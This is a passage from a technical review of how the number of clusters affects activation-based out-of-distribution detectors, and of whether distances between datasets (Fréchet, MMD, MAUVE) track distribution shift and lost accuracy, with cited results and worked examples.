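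Boxes can also enclose empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five activations: (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). One box around all five has an area of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Splitting them into two clusters, the first two points and the last three, gives boxes with areas of 0.04 and 0.05, which together are an eighth of the large box's area. An input at (0.6, 0.6) lies inside the large box but outside both small ones.

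In general, suppose a cluster $C$ splits into $C_1$ and $C_2$. Neither part contains a value lower than the lowest in $C$ or higher than the highest, so both new boxes lie inside the old one:

$$B(C_1)\cup B(C_2)\subseteq B(C).$$

Splitting clusters can therefore only shrink the accepted region. The detector still rejects everything it rejected before, and it may reject more inputs, both OOD and ID. This guarantee does not apply to rerunning k-means with a larger $K$, because a new cluster may combine parts of several old ones.

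### What it costs

The extra ID rejections are easy to estimate. Take a cluster with $n$ reference examples and a new input from the same distribution. On any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ values, so it falls outside the box with probability $2/(n+1)$. If $d$ coordinates vary independently, the box rejects the input with probability

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^{d}.$$

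With ten coordinates, the rate is 0.4% for a cluster of 5,000 examples but about 25% for a cluster of 71, the average size when 5,000 examples are split into 70 clusters. Coordinates in real networks are correlated, which lowers these rates.

With a graded score, the engineer can raise the threshold until the detector again accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs, but the higher threshold also lets through more OOD inputs. Finer clusters improve detection only if they raise OOD scores more than ID scores.

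Mahalanobis distance needs more examples per cluster when each cluster has its own covariance matrix. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a ResNet-50 activation has 2,048 dimensions, so a single cluster containing all the images has about 24 examples per dimension. Fifty equal clusters have only 1,000 examples each. After subtracting their mean, 1,000 examples span at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,049 others. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the distance is undefined.

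Estimates become unreliable well before that point. For Gaussian data, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the reference examples from their own mean averages almost exactly $d$, while for new ID inputs it averages about

$$d\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}.$$

With all 50,000 examples in one cluster, the average distance is 4% larger for new inputs than for the reference examples. With 20 clusters of 2,500 examples, it is 5.6 times as large. This inflation differs between inputs, so it can change their ranking. It arises because the distance gives far too much weight to directions in which the sample happens to vary too little.

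One way to reduce this problem is to give all clusters the same covariance matrix, as Lee and colleagues did for their classes. Another is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one so that no direction has zero variance. Sehwag and colleagues used it to estimate the covariance of OOD data from a few images.

For detection, Kroeger and Bindschaedler avoided the problem by summarising each activation vector with six numbers, including its mean, maximum and length, and fitting a Gaussian mixture to those. A covariance matrix for six numbers has only 21 distinct entries, so 1,000 examples per cluster are plenty, but the summary discards most of the activation.

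### Purity and the limit of one cluster per example

We can't choose $K$ by purity alone, because splitting a cluster never lowers purity. If each of 300 documents has its own cluster, purity is 1 regardless of the activations.

A fairer measure uses half of the documents to form and label the clusters and the other half to measure purity. With one cluster per document in the first half, purity is the accuracy of giving each document in the second half the label of its nearest neighbor in the first, which can be low. But this measures only how well the known domains separate, and detection depends on where the activations of unfamiliar inputs lie.

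When every reference example is its own cluster, the distance to the nearest centroid is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the kNN detector with $k=1$ is the limit of ever finer clustering. A larger $k$ makes the detector less sensitive to single odd examples. A box around one example, however, is a single point, so a box test that only accepts or rejects would reject almost every new input.

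Published results on one set of ResNet-18 classifiers allow a rough comparison of coarse clusters, fine clusters and none. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested a version of their boxes that used only the penultimate layer, with their usual square-root rule for the number of clusters. They also listed results for kNN distance and for relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses one cluster per class. The AUROCs were:

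| Reference and kind of OOD data | Relative Mahalanobis, 1 cluster per class | Boxes, about 70 (CIFAR-10) or 22 (CIFAR-100) per class | kNN, no clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.829 | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.802 |

No row varies by more than 0.011. A very fine division of the data brought no large advantage here, although the methods differ in more than their clusters, so this doesn't isolate the effect of $K$. On ImageNet, the differences were larger and depended on the shift. kNN distance had a higher AUROC than relative Mahalanobis distance for far OOD images (0.902 against 0.864) but a lower one for near OOD images (0.711 against 0.770).

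### Varying K on small photographs

Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of clusters, $K$, with CIFAR-10 as the reference and CIFAR-100 as OOD. They took activations from the end of each block of layers in a residual network and gave every cluster its own covariance matrix. As $K$ increased, AUROC rose in the first three blocks but fell in the last. The last block gave the best detection, so they used a single cluster in their main experiments.

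They trained this network without labels, by pulling altered copies of the same image together and pushing different images apart. This training doesn't reward the network for grouping images by class, which may explain why extra clusters didn't help. However, one cluster also worked best when they used labels to decide which images to pull together, but an ordinary classifier benefited from more clusters.

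The fall in AUROC in the last block may come from poor covariance estimates as well as from a lack of separate clusters. In standard residual networks, each block has twice as many channels as the one before, so the last block's covariance matrices have the most dimensions and are the hardest to estimate.

Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, questioned whether one cluster was generally the best choice. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, with a contrastive loss that uses labels, or with SimCLR, the label-free method that Sehwag and colleagues had used. They compared a single cluster, one cluster per true class, and clusters from k-means or a Gaussian mixture with $K$ = 5, 10, 15 and more. For each, they tested detection with cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance.

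The effect of the number of clusters, $K$, depended on the distance measure. With cosine similarity, a single cluster did poorly. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose until about ten clusters for the contrastive network trained with labels and until slightly more for SimCLR. On CIFAR-100, it kept rising for both as $K$ grew. With Mahalanobis distance, SimCLR did best with one cluster and got worse as $K$ grew, while the networks trained with labels changed little.

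This pattern fits the arithmetic above. Cosine similarity needs only a centre for each cluster, which even a small cluster can provide. Mahalanobis distance also needs a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate in 2,048 dimensions from CIFAR-100's 500 training images per class. When the clusters were the true classes, cosine similarity always did better than Mahalanobis distance.

Cosine similarity can fail with one cluster. Suppose two classes point in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their common centre points halfway between them, so a typical ID input has a similarity of 0.71 to it. An OOD input that points exactly halfway has a similarity of 1, so it looks more typical than any member of either class.

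Detection did not require well-separated clusters. For the contrastive network trained with labels, ten k-means clusters on CIFAR-10 had a purity of around 90%. SimCLR's classes overlapped heavily, yet with one cluster and Mahalanobis distance it gave the best detection of CIFAR-100 images. With the roles of the two datasets reversed, cross-entropy training with true classes and cosine similarity worked best. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found no clear winner and "not even a solid trend, yet".

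They also tested whether each cluster should have its own threshold. In most cases, one shared threshold did slightly better, even though it looks too loose for some clusters and too strict for others. The radius that contained 95% of a cluster's training images was almost 2.5 times as large for the widest cluster as for the narrowest. They attribute the shared threshold's better results to overlap between clusters.

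### Varying K for boxes

Wu and colleagues studied finer clustering in a network that classifies handwritten digits, using pictures of clothing as unknown inputs. They added clusters until one more would reduce the k-means total, $I_K$, by less than a chosen share $\tau$:

$$1-\frac{I_{K+1}}{I_K}<\tau.$$

If the totals for one to four clusters are 100, 60, 50 and 47, the reductions are 40%, 17% and 6%. With $\tau=0.1$ the procedure stops at three clusters, and with $\tau=0.5$ it stops at one. The experiment used 12 values of $\tau$ for each of the ten digits at each of four layers, which made 480 detectors, and tested them on 10,000 pictures of digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing.

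At the output layer, coarse boxes rarely rejected a digit but accepted a lot of clothing. Smaller boxes rejected more of it, and the number of correctly accepted digits usually fell only when $\tau$ was below 0.1. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, $\tau$ made no difference.

Finer clustering plausibly rejects few new digits by mistake, because this layer has only ten numbers and each digit has about 6,000 training images. If the ten numbers varied independently, boxes around clusters of 300 images would reject about 6% of new digits. Wu and colleagues warn that very small clusters overfit and that a box around a single example is pointless.

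Yahiaoui and colleagues found a less consistent benefit when they varied the number of clusters per class and the clustering method. With complete linkage, which merges the groups whose farthest members are closest, more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 for near and far OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, more clusters made detection of near OOD images slightly worse. They attribute this to CIFAR-100's smaller classes, whose highest and lowest values are noisier. Their square-root rule splits a CIFAR-100 class of 500 images into 22 clusters of about 23 images each. A new ID image therefore falls outside its box on 8% of the recorded variables, compared with 3% for CIFAR-10.

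The effect of $K$ also depended on the clustering method. With single linkage, AUROC hardly changed as $K$ increased. This method merges the groups whose *nearest* members are closest, which tends to produce long chains, so adding clusters barely reduces the space inside the boxes. K-means did worse than complete linkage, and average linkage usually fell between single and complete linkage. Changing the variables used to form the clusters shifted average AUROC by at most 0.014.

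### A detector that needs several clusters

$K$ has the largest effect on a detector that processes one coordinate at a time. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt et al., 2025) builds this detector from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which apply a separate adjustable curve to each input coordinate. Training changes a curve mainly near the values that occur in the training data. The detector compares the curves of a network trained on ID activations with those of an untrained copy. If the two networks respond alike to a new input, that input's values were probably rare or absent in training.

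This detector can't recognise when familiar values are combined in an unfamiliar way. Suppose the reference activations form an L, with one arm along each axis from 0 to 1. An input at (1, 1) is far from both arms, but each of its coordinates is familiar. The remedy was to divide the reference set with k-means, train one network on each part, and take the highest familiarity score. If each arm of the L is its own part, (1, 1) has an unfamiliar coordinate relative to each part.

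With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the average AUROC over six OOD collections was:

| Parts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 0.941 |
| 20 | 0.941 |
| 30 | 0.941 |

The improvement stopped at ten parts, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Small parts seem to reduce this method's performance only slightly, since AUROC was still 0.932 with only five training images per class. On an artificial dataset in which the output depends on combinations of inputs, AUROC rose from 0.521 with one part to 0.694 with four. Using more than one part did not help on house-price and wine-quality data.

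Canevaro and colleagues also replaced k-means with other clustering algorithms. Spectral clustering, agglomerative clustering, bisecting k-means and BIRCH all had an AUROC of about 0.941, the same as k-means, while DBSCAN had 0.898. DBSCAN groups points in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned, and the researchers put all the unassigned images into one extra cluster. That cluster could cover widely separated regions, so it made many unfamiliar inputs look familiar. The classes of CIFAR-10 are well separated in a good classifier, so most algorithms should find roughly the same groups. The agreement among the other five is therefore only weak evidence that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter.

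### When the data have no natural clusters

Some activations don't form separate groups. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, studied a network that decodes radio signals. They used HDBSCAN to cluster its activations, a method that sets the number of clusters automatically and can leave points unassigned. With the settings recommended in earlier work, it left 59% to 97% of the signals unassigned. When they tuned it to assign more, nearly all the signals fell into one cluster. A two-dimensional plot showed a continuous band ordered mainly by signal strength relative to noise.

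They could still use the result for detection by treating unassigned signals as OOD. The OOD signals came from a simulated radio channel with unusually long echoes. The original method assigned 91.8% of ID signals to a cluster, but also 15.6% of OOD signals. The refined method assigned 79.0% of ID signals and only two OOD signals. It is unclear which method is better, because the refined one also rejected 21% of ID signals, compared with 8% for the original.

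More clusters can improve detection even when the data has no natural groups, because small clusters can cover a continuous shape more closely. Suppose reference activations are spread evenly along a line from (0, 0) to (10, 0). With one centroid at (5, 0), the detector needs a radius of 4.75 to accept 95% of them, so it also accepts an OOD input at (5, 3). With ten evenly spaced centroids, it needs a radius of 0.475, so it rejects that input. The best $K$ for detection can therefore be larger than the number of real groups in the data.

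Comparable tests of how $K$ affects detection with language-model activations are hard to find. Aharoni and Goldberg varied $K$ but measured cluster purity, not detection. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means five times at each of several values of $K$ on the fixed vectors GPT-2 assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary. The runs agreed less as $K$ rose, although agreement stayed far above chance.

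Finer clustering would probably help more after fine-tuning, judging by the angles that Uppaal and colleagues measured. In pretrained RoBERTa, the news categories overlapped so heavily that splitting them into separate clusters would remove little empty space. After fine-tuning, their centres were almost at right angles, so a single cluster covering them all would include a lot of empty space.

### Choosing K without OOD examples

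An engineer who has no OOD data can't choose $K$ by comparing AUROCs. Sehwag and colleagues, for example, reported their supervised baseline with whichever clusters or class labels worked best, which they could only know from the OOD results. ID data alone isn't enough to choose the best $K$, because the best $K$ depends on where the OOD inputs are. In the example with news at 0 and recipes at 10, a detector needs two clusters to catch legal opinions at 5, but only one to catch an input at 30.

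If held-out ID inputs score much higher than the examples used to form the clusters, the clusters fit those examples too closely and $K$ is too large. This strictly limits $K$ when Mahalanobis distance uses a separate covariance matrix for each cluster. With 50,000 examples in 2,048 dimensions, even five equal clusters make the average squared distance of new ID inputs 26% larger than that of the reference examples. In such cases, it is better to use very few clusters, or a shared or shrunken covariance matrix.

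Misclassified ID inputs can show that $K$ is too small. Wu and colleagues drew separate boxes around the activations of correctly and incorrectly classified training examples, and marked an input as uncertain if its activation fell in both kinds of box. In their example, a network correctly assigns four inputs to class 1. Two have activations at (0.078, 0.062) and (0.222, 0.162), and the other two at (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). Two inputs wrongly assigned to the class fall between these pairs, at (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct activations contains both errors, but a separate box around each pair excludes them. If many inputs are uncertain, either the boxes are too coarse or the network mixes the classes. This check requires labels and enough errors, and the errors may not resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later.

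The benefit of a larger $K$ also depends on the score. Boxes, cosine similarity and one-coordinate detectors describe each cluster crudely, and in the experiments they often improved with several clusters. For these scores, a modest number of clusters per class is a reasonable starting point if each cluster keeps enough examples. Yahiaoui and colleagues used their square-root rule without tuning it on OOD data and found that results changed little with their settings. kNN distance requires choosing the number of neighbors $k$ instead of the number of clusters $K$.

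When the reference set has labelled domains or classes, the engineer can also leave one out, build the detector from the rest at several values of $K$, and measure how well each version detects the omitted group. Repeating this for every group gives an estimate of how well each $K$ detects real unfamiliar data. The best $K$ in this test is the one that detects groups resembling the known ones, so it may work badly on data from a very different source.

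## Whether distances between whole datasets track shift and lost accuracy

The detectors described so far score one input at a time. Someone who runs a news filter may instead want to know whether this month's documents as a whole still resemble the reference set, which can be easier to determine. Suppose new documents score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than reference documents along one direction of activation space. A random new document then scores higher than a random reference document only 56% of the time. But the mean of 1,000 documents typically varies by chance by only about 0.03 standard deviations from batch to batch, so a shift of 0.2 is more than six times that variation.

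### Measuring the distance between two batches

The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariance matrices of two sets of activations. With $\mu_P$ and $\Sigma_P$ for the reference and $\mu_Q$ and $\Sigma_Q$ for the new batch, it is

$$\mathrm{FD}(P,Q)=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. (Some authors use the name for the square root of this quantity.) In one dimension it simplifies to $(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2+(\sigma_P-\sigma_Q)^2$.

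Suppose news articles have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and legal opinions have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The Fréchet distance between them is $1^2+2^2=5$, while a second large batch of news would have a distance near 0. Individually, the legal opinions look more typical of news than the news articles do, because their mean squared distance from the news mean is 2, compared with 9 for the articles. The Fréchet distance avoids this reversal because it counts a decrease in spread as a difference, just as it does an increase.

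Two batches can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes, in which case their Fréchet distance is 0. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a similarity score that is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from one distribution and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. Suppose half of the reference activations are at −1 and half at 1, while three quarters of the new ones are at 0 and an eighth each at −2 and 2. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, but with the kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ the squared MMD is about 0.15. The engineer has to choose how quickly the kernel falls, and a poor choice can hide a difference.

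A simpler method compares one neuron at a time. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) divides each neuron's range into bins and counts the inputs in each bin. It treats two datasets as similar if, for every neuron, no bin's share of inputs differs between them by more than a chosen amount. If a neuron's shares are 50%, 30% and 20% in testing and 40%, 30% and 30% in operation, the largest difference is 10 percentage points. A device in the field has to store only the counts, not the images. But separate histograms can't show a change in how neurons vary together.

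### How many inputs a test needs

Two batches from the same source never match exactly, so the engineer needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling, as Ponde and colleagues did with their tweets. The engineer pools the two batches, splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance between the groups. The engineer repeats this many times and reports a shift if the original distance is larger than 95% of the distances between the random groups.

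Very small batches make this impossible. If the reference values are 1, 2 and 3 and the new ones are 4, 5 and 6, there are 20 ways to split the six values into two groups of three. Two of those splits separate the low values from the high ones completely, so a separation this clear would occur by chance 10% of the time. With five values on each side, it would occur by chance only 0.8% of the time (2 of 252 splits).

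Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, measured how the number of inputs affects detection in small image classifiers. They multiplied each value in an activation by each of the weights that carry it to the next layer, then compared the resulting table of numbers with the average table for each class. The squared distance between an image's table and the average for class $c$ works out as

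$$\sum_i (x_i-m_{ci})^2\sum_j W_{ji}^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th value of the image's activation, $m_{ci}$ is its average over class $c$, and $W_{ji}$ is its weight to neuron $j$ of the next layer. This is an ordinary distance to a class centre, except that values with more influence on the next layer count for more.

With ten classes, each image has ten such distances. Arnal and colleagues compared the two batches on each distance with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the batches' cumulative distributions. Statisticians know how large this gap gets by chance, so the test doesn't need shuffling. Because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, Arnal and colleagues reported a shift only if at least one test was significant at the 0.5% level.

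They added noise, blur or geometric distortion to images from five collections, at six strengths, and altered a quarter, half or all of the images. The table gives the share of shifted batches that they detected, averaged over all these settings, using either the distances or the classifier's output probabilities:

| Images per batch | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to class averages | 7.4% | 27.6% | 40.7% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
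| Output probabilities | 4.0% | 15.6% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 59.2% |

These averages mix very easy and very hard shifts. In one case, where half of a set of handwritten digits had mild noise, the distances detected 2.7% of shifted batches of 10 images and 99.9% of shifted batches of 1,000.

The choice of layer also mattered. For pictures of clothing, distances at the last layer reached 44.9%, slightly worse than the 46.2% for output probabilities, but distances two layers earlier reached 53.7%. This agrees with the second view, since layers near the output may keep less of the information that isn't needed to predict the labels.

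### Different data and lost accuracy

Arnal and colleagues reliably detected blur in images of digits and clothing, even though it barely affected accuracy. With 100 digits per batch, half of them strongly blurred, they detected 92.4% of shifts using the distances but only 5.3% using the output probabilities. Missing the blur is a problem for someone who wants to know whether the camera has changed, but it is harmless if they only need correct labels.

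The comparison of Indian and Turkish roads addressed whether activation distance grows as data become more different. Aharoni and Goldberg addressed the separate question of whether it grows as performance falls, and reported a correlation of 0.81 with translation quality.

Distance can be large without any loss of accuracy if activations move in directions that the classifier ignores. Large batches also make trivial differences detectable. With a million documents in each batch, a shift of 0.005 standard deviations is 3.5 times the standard error. Accuracy can also fall with no change in activations. If an editor moves articles about chip makers from "business" to "technology", their activations stay the same, but the classifier's labels for them are now wrong.

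Cheng and colleagues point out that performance can also change when every input is familiar. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of political articles and 70% of sports articles. If the mix changes from 90% politics to 90% sports, accuracy falls from 96% to 73%. The reverse change raises accuracy by the same amount, but the Fréchet distance and MMD are the same for both changes.

Cheng and colleagues proposed estimating a network's accuracy in operation from old labelled data. They remove the fewest test images needed to make the neuron histograms match those recorded in operation, then re-evaluate the network on the rest. They tried this with 20 neurons, 5,300 operational images of digits, and a test set with too many 7s, 8s and 9s. Removing images brought the mix of digits closer to the operational one. The trial compared only these mixes, so it is evidence that the histograms track the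 data but doesn't show whether they predict accuracy.

### Corrupted photographs

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested whether distance predicts lost accuracy. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test images, corrupted in 19 ways, such as with fog or noise, at five strengths. Two of the corrupted sets had almost the same MMD from the training data (87.63 and 88.35), but ResNet-50's accuracy was 66.5% on one and 47.7% on the other. Another pair had almost the same Fréchet distance (223.36 and 224.04), but accuracies of 61.1% and 47.0%.

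Xie and colleagues concluded that distance is not a reliable substitute for measuring accuracy. However, they chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, and the Fréchet distance predicted error well over all 95 corrupted sets of 10,000 images each. The table shows averages over three networks. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in error that a straight line explains. The last two columns are for the dispersion score, which Xie and colleagues proposed as an alternative.

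| Training data | Fréchet, $R^2$ | Fréchet, Spearman | Dispersion, $R^2$ | Dispersion, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.874 | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.988 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.847 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.987 |

The high correlations are compatible with the pairs of sets that have equal distances but very different accuracies. If error rates varied between sets with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an $R^2$ of 0.86 would still leave typical prediction errors of nearly 6 points. The 95 sets form 4,465 pairs, so we should expect a few pairs like these.

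The design probably raises the correlations too. Each type of corruption appears at five strengths, and making a corruption stronger usually increases both distance and error. The prediction also relies on a line fitted to corrupted sets with known labels. There is no reason to expect the same line to hold for a different kind of shift, such as photographs from another country.

The dispersion score doesn't use the training data at all. It groups the new images by predicted class and measures how far the centre of each group, $\mu_j$, lies from the mean of the whole batch, $\bar\mu$:

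$$S=\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\,\lVert\mu_j-\bar\mu\rVert^2}{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $m_j$ is the number of images in group $j$. As corruption makes images harder to classify, the groups move closer together. The score worked well even with only 50 images. The spread of images *within* the groups, by contrast, had little relation to error, and k-means clusters were a poor replacement for predicted classes, especially when there were many classes. These results suit the third view. The activations contained good information about lost accuracy, and distances among the new images captured it better than distance from the training data.

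### Text from unfamiliar language models

In a test on text, greater distance was not associated with worse performance. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five classifiers, including BERT and RoBERTa, to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones. They then tested the classifiers on answers from five other language models, using 200 answers per model for each of two question collections, HC3 and ELI5. They measured how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's using DeBERTa-v3 activations reduced to 64 dimensions.

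AUROC tended to drop less for more distant models, the opposite of what we would expect if distance predicted failure. The Spearman correlation between Fréchet distance and the drop in AUROC was −0.369 on HC3 (p = 0.070) and −0.322 on ELI5 (p = 0.117). With KL divergence, it was −0.298 on HC3 (p = 0.148) and −0.443 on ELI5 (p = 0.027).

This is only weak evidence that the relationship is negative. Five classifiers and five language models make 25 pairs, but each collection provides only five different distances, so the pairs are not independent and the p-values overstate the evidence. Baidya and colleagues also report a Wasserstein distance, but their Fréchet distance is its square, so the two necessarily give the same rank correlations. The drops on HC3 were also small, mostly below 0.06, which left little for any distance to predict. All the distances came from DeBERTa-v3, although four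 of the five classifiers were other networks.

Distance from ChatGPT's answers also doesn't account for direction. Suppose ChatGPT's answers are at 0 on a line and human answers are at 10. If one language model's answers are at −5 and another's are at 4, the first model is farther from ChatGPT, but its answers are easier to distinguish from human ones. This could explain why two versions of Qwen2.5, the models closest to ChatGPT, tended to cause the largest drops.

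The worst failure was DeBERTa-v3 trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61, whichever of the five models wrote the answers.

### Prompts from other users

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided a large collection of real chatbot conversations by date, user group and location. They fine-tuned each of three language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 different selections, producing 81 models. They tested these in 192 combinations of training and test data, with 100 prompts for each combination and base model. They used GPT-4o to judge each answer against that of an "oracle", a model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts.

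To measure shift, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over a prompt and computed MAUVE from 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. MAUVE divides the activations into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. It is close to 1 for similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones. The averages were:

| Test prompts from | MAUVE | Losses to the oracle | Wins |
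|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other locations | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random selections had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so the measure clearly detected all three kinds of shift. User groups had the smallest shift but nearly the highest loss rate, so MAUVE did not rank the shifts by their effect on performance. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the mean of the three loss rates, not a fall in accuracy.

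The loss rates are hard to compare between rows because the oracles were trained differently. For a test on month 7, the oracle trained on months 0 to 7, so most of its data came from earlier months that the other model had also seen. For user groups and locations, the oracle trained entirely on the group or location being tested. That difference alone would make the losses over time look smaller.

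Comparisons within a row avoid this problem. As the gap between training and test months grew, the measured shift and the loss rate both increased, though Seegmiller and Preum give no correlation coefficient. Among locations, training on prompts from Tokyo and testing on prompts from California gave an unusually high MAUVE, 0.54, and a loss rate of 77% instead of the usual 88%.

### Drift over the years

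Web text also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured this in three collections used to train language models, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. For each year, the paper computed the mean activation of the documents in a text-embedding model and measured its distance from the 2013 mean. The distance grew almost steadily in all three collections. In one collection, it grew about as large as the distance between two of the collections in 2013. Some of this drift came from how the data were gathered. In 2017, for example, the web archive behind all three expanded its coverage, and the number of websites in each collection at least doubled.

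Thomas and colleagues studied performance separately. For each year of each collection, they trained a new language model with 411 million parameters and tested it on the other years. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

Subtracting $L(t,t)$ removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict. Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and testing.

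Distance and excess loss both increase with time, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The distance between two yearly means is also the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why models trained on older text and tested on newer text did worse than models tested in the opposite direction.

Newer data do not always lower performance, either. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers. An engineer with recent labelled data can measure performance directly. In tests of 19 open models on 12 datasets, predicting each year's score from the previous year's score instead of the mean of all earlier years reduced the average error by about a third.

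### Choosing between versions of a model

Activation statistics can help with a related but easier task, choosing which version of a model to use on new data. In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) choose between checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different stages of training. They summarise the activations at every layer for both the original data and a few unlabelled examples of the new data, and track how each summary changes across checkpoints. They select the last checkpoint before the two summaries start moving in opposite directions.

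For example, suppose that over four checkpoints, the average activity in one layer is 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 on the original data, and 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 on the new data. Both averages rise until the third checkpoint, after which the new-data average falls, so the engineer would choose the third checkpoint. A single absolute distance between the two sets of activations would not show this change of direction.

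Guiroy and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and used photographs of food, plants and wildlife as the new data. They report that the checkpoints their method chose performed better on the new data than those chosen by established methods, and that it chose well with as few as five unlabelled examples. The method doesn't estimate accuracy, so these results don't show how well a distance predicts it.

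It also assumes that performance on the new data improves up to some point in training and then declines. If the new data are very similar to the original data, the summaries may never visibly diverge. In that case, the method selects the checkpoint that performs best on the original data, which is probably close to the best one for the new data too.
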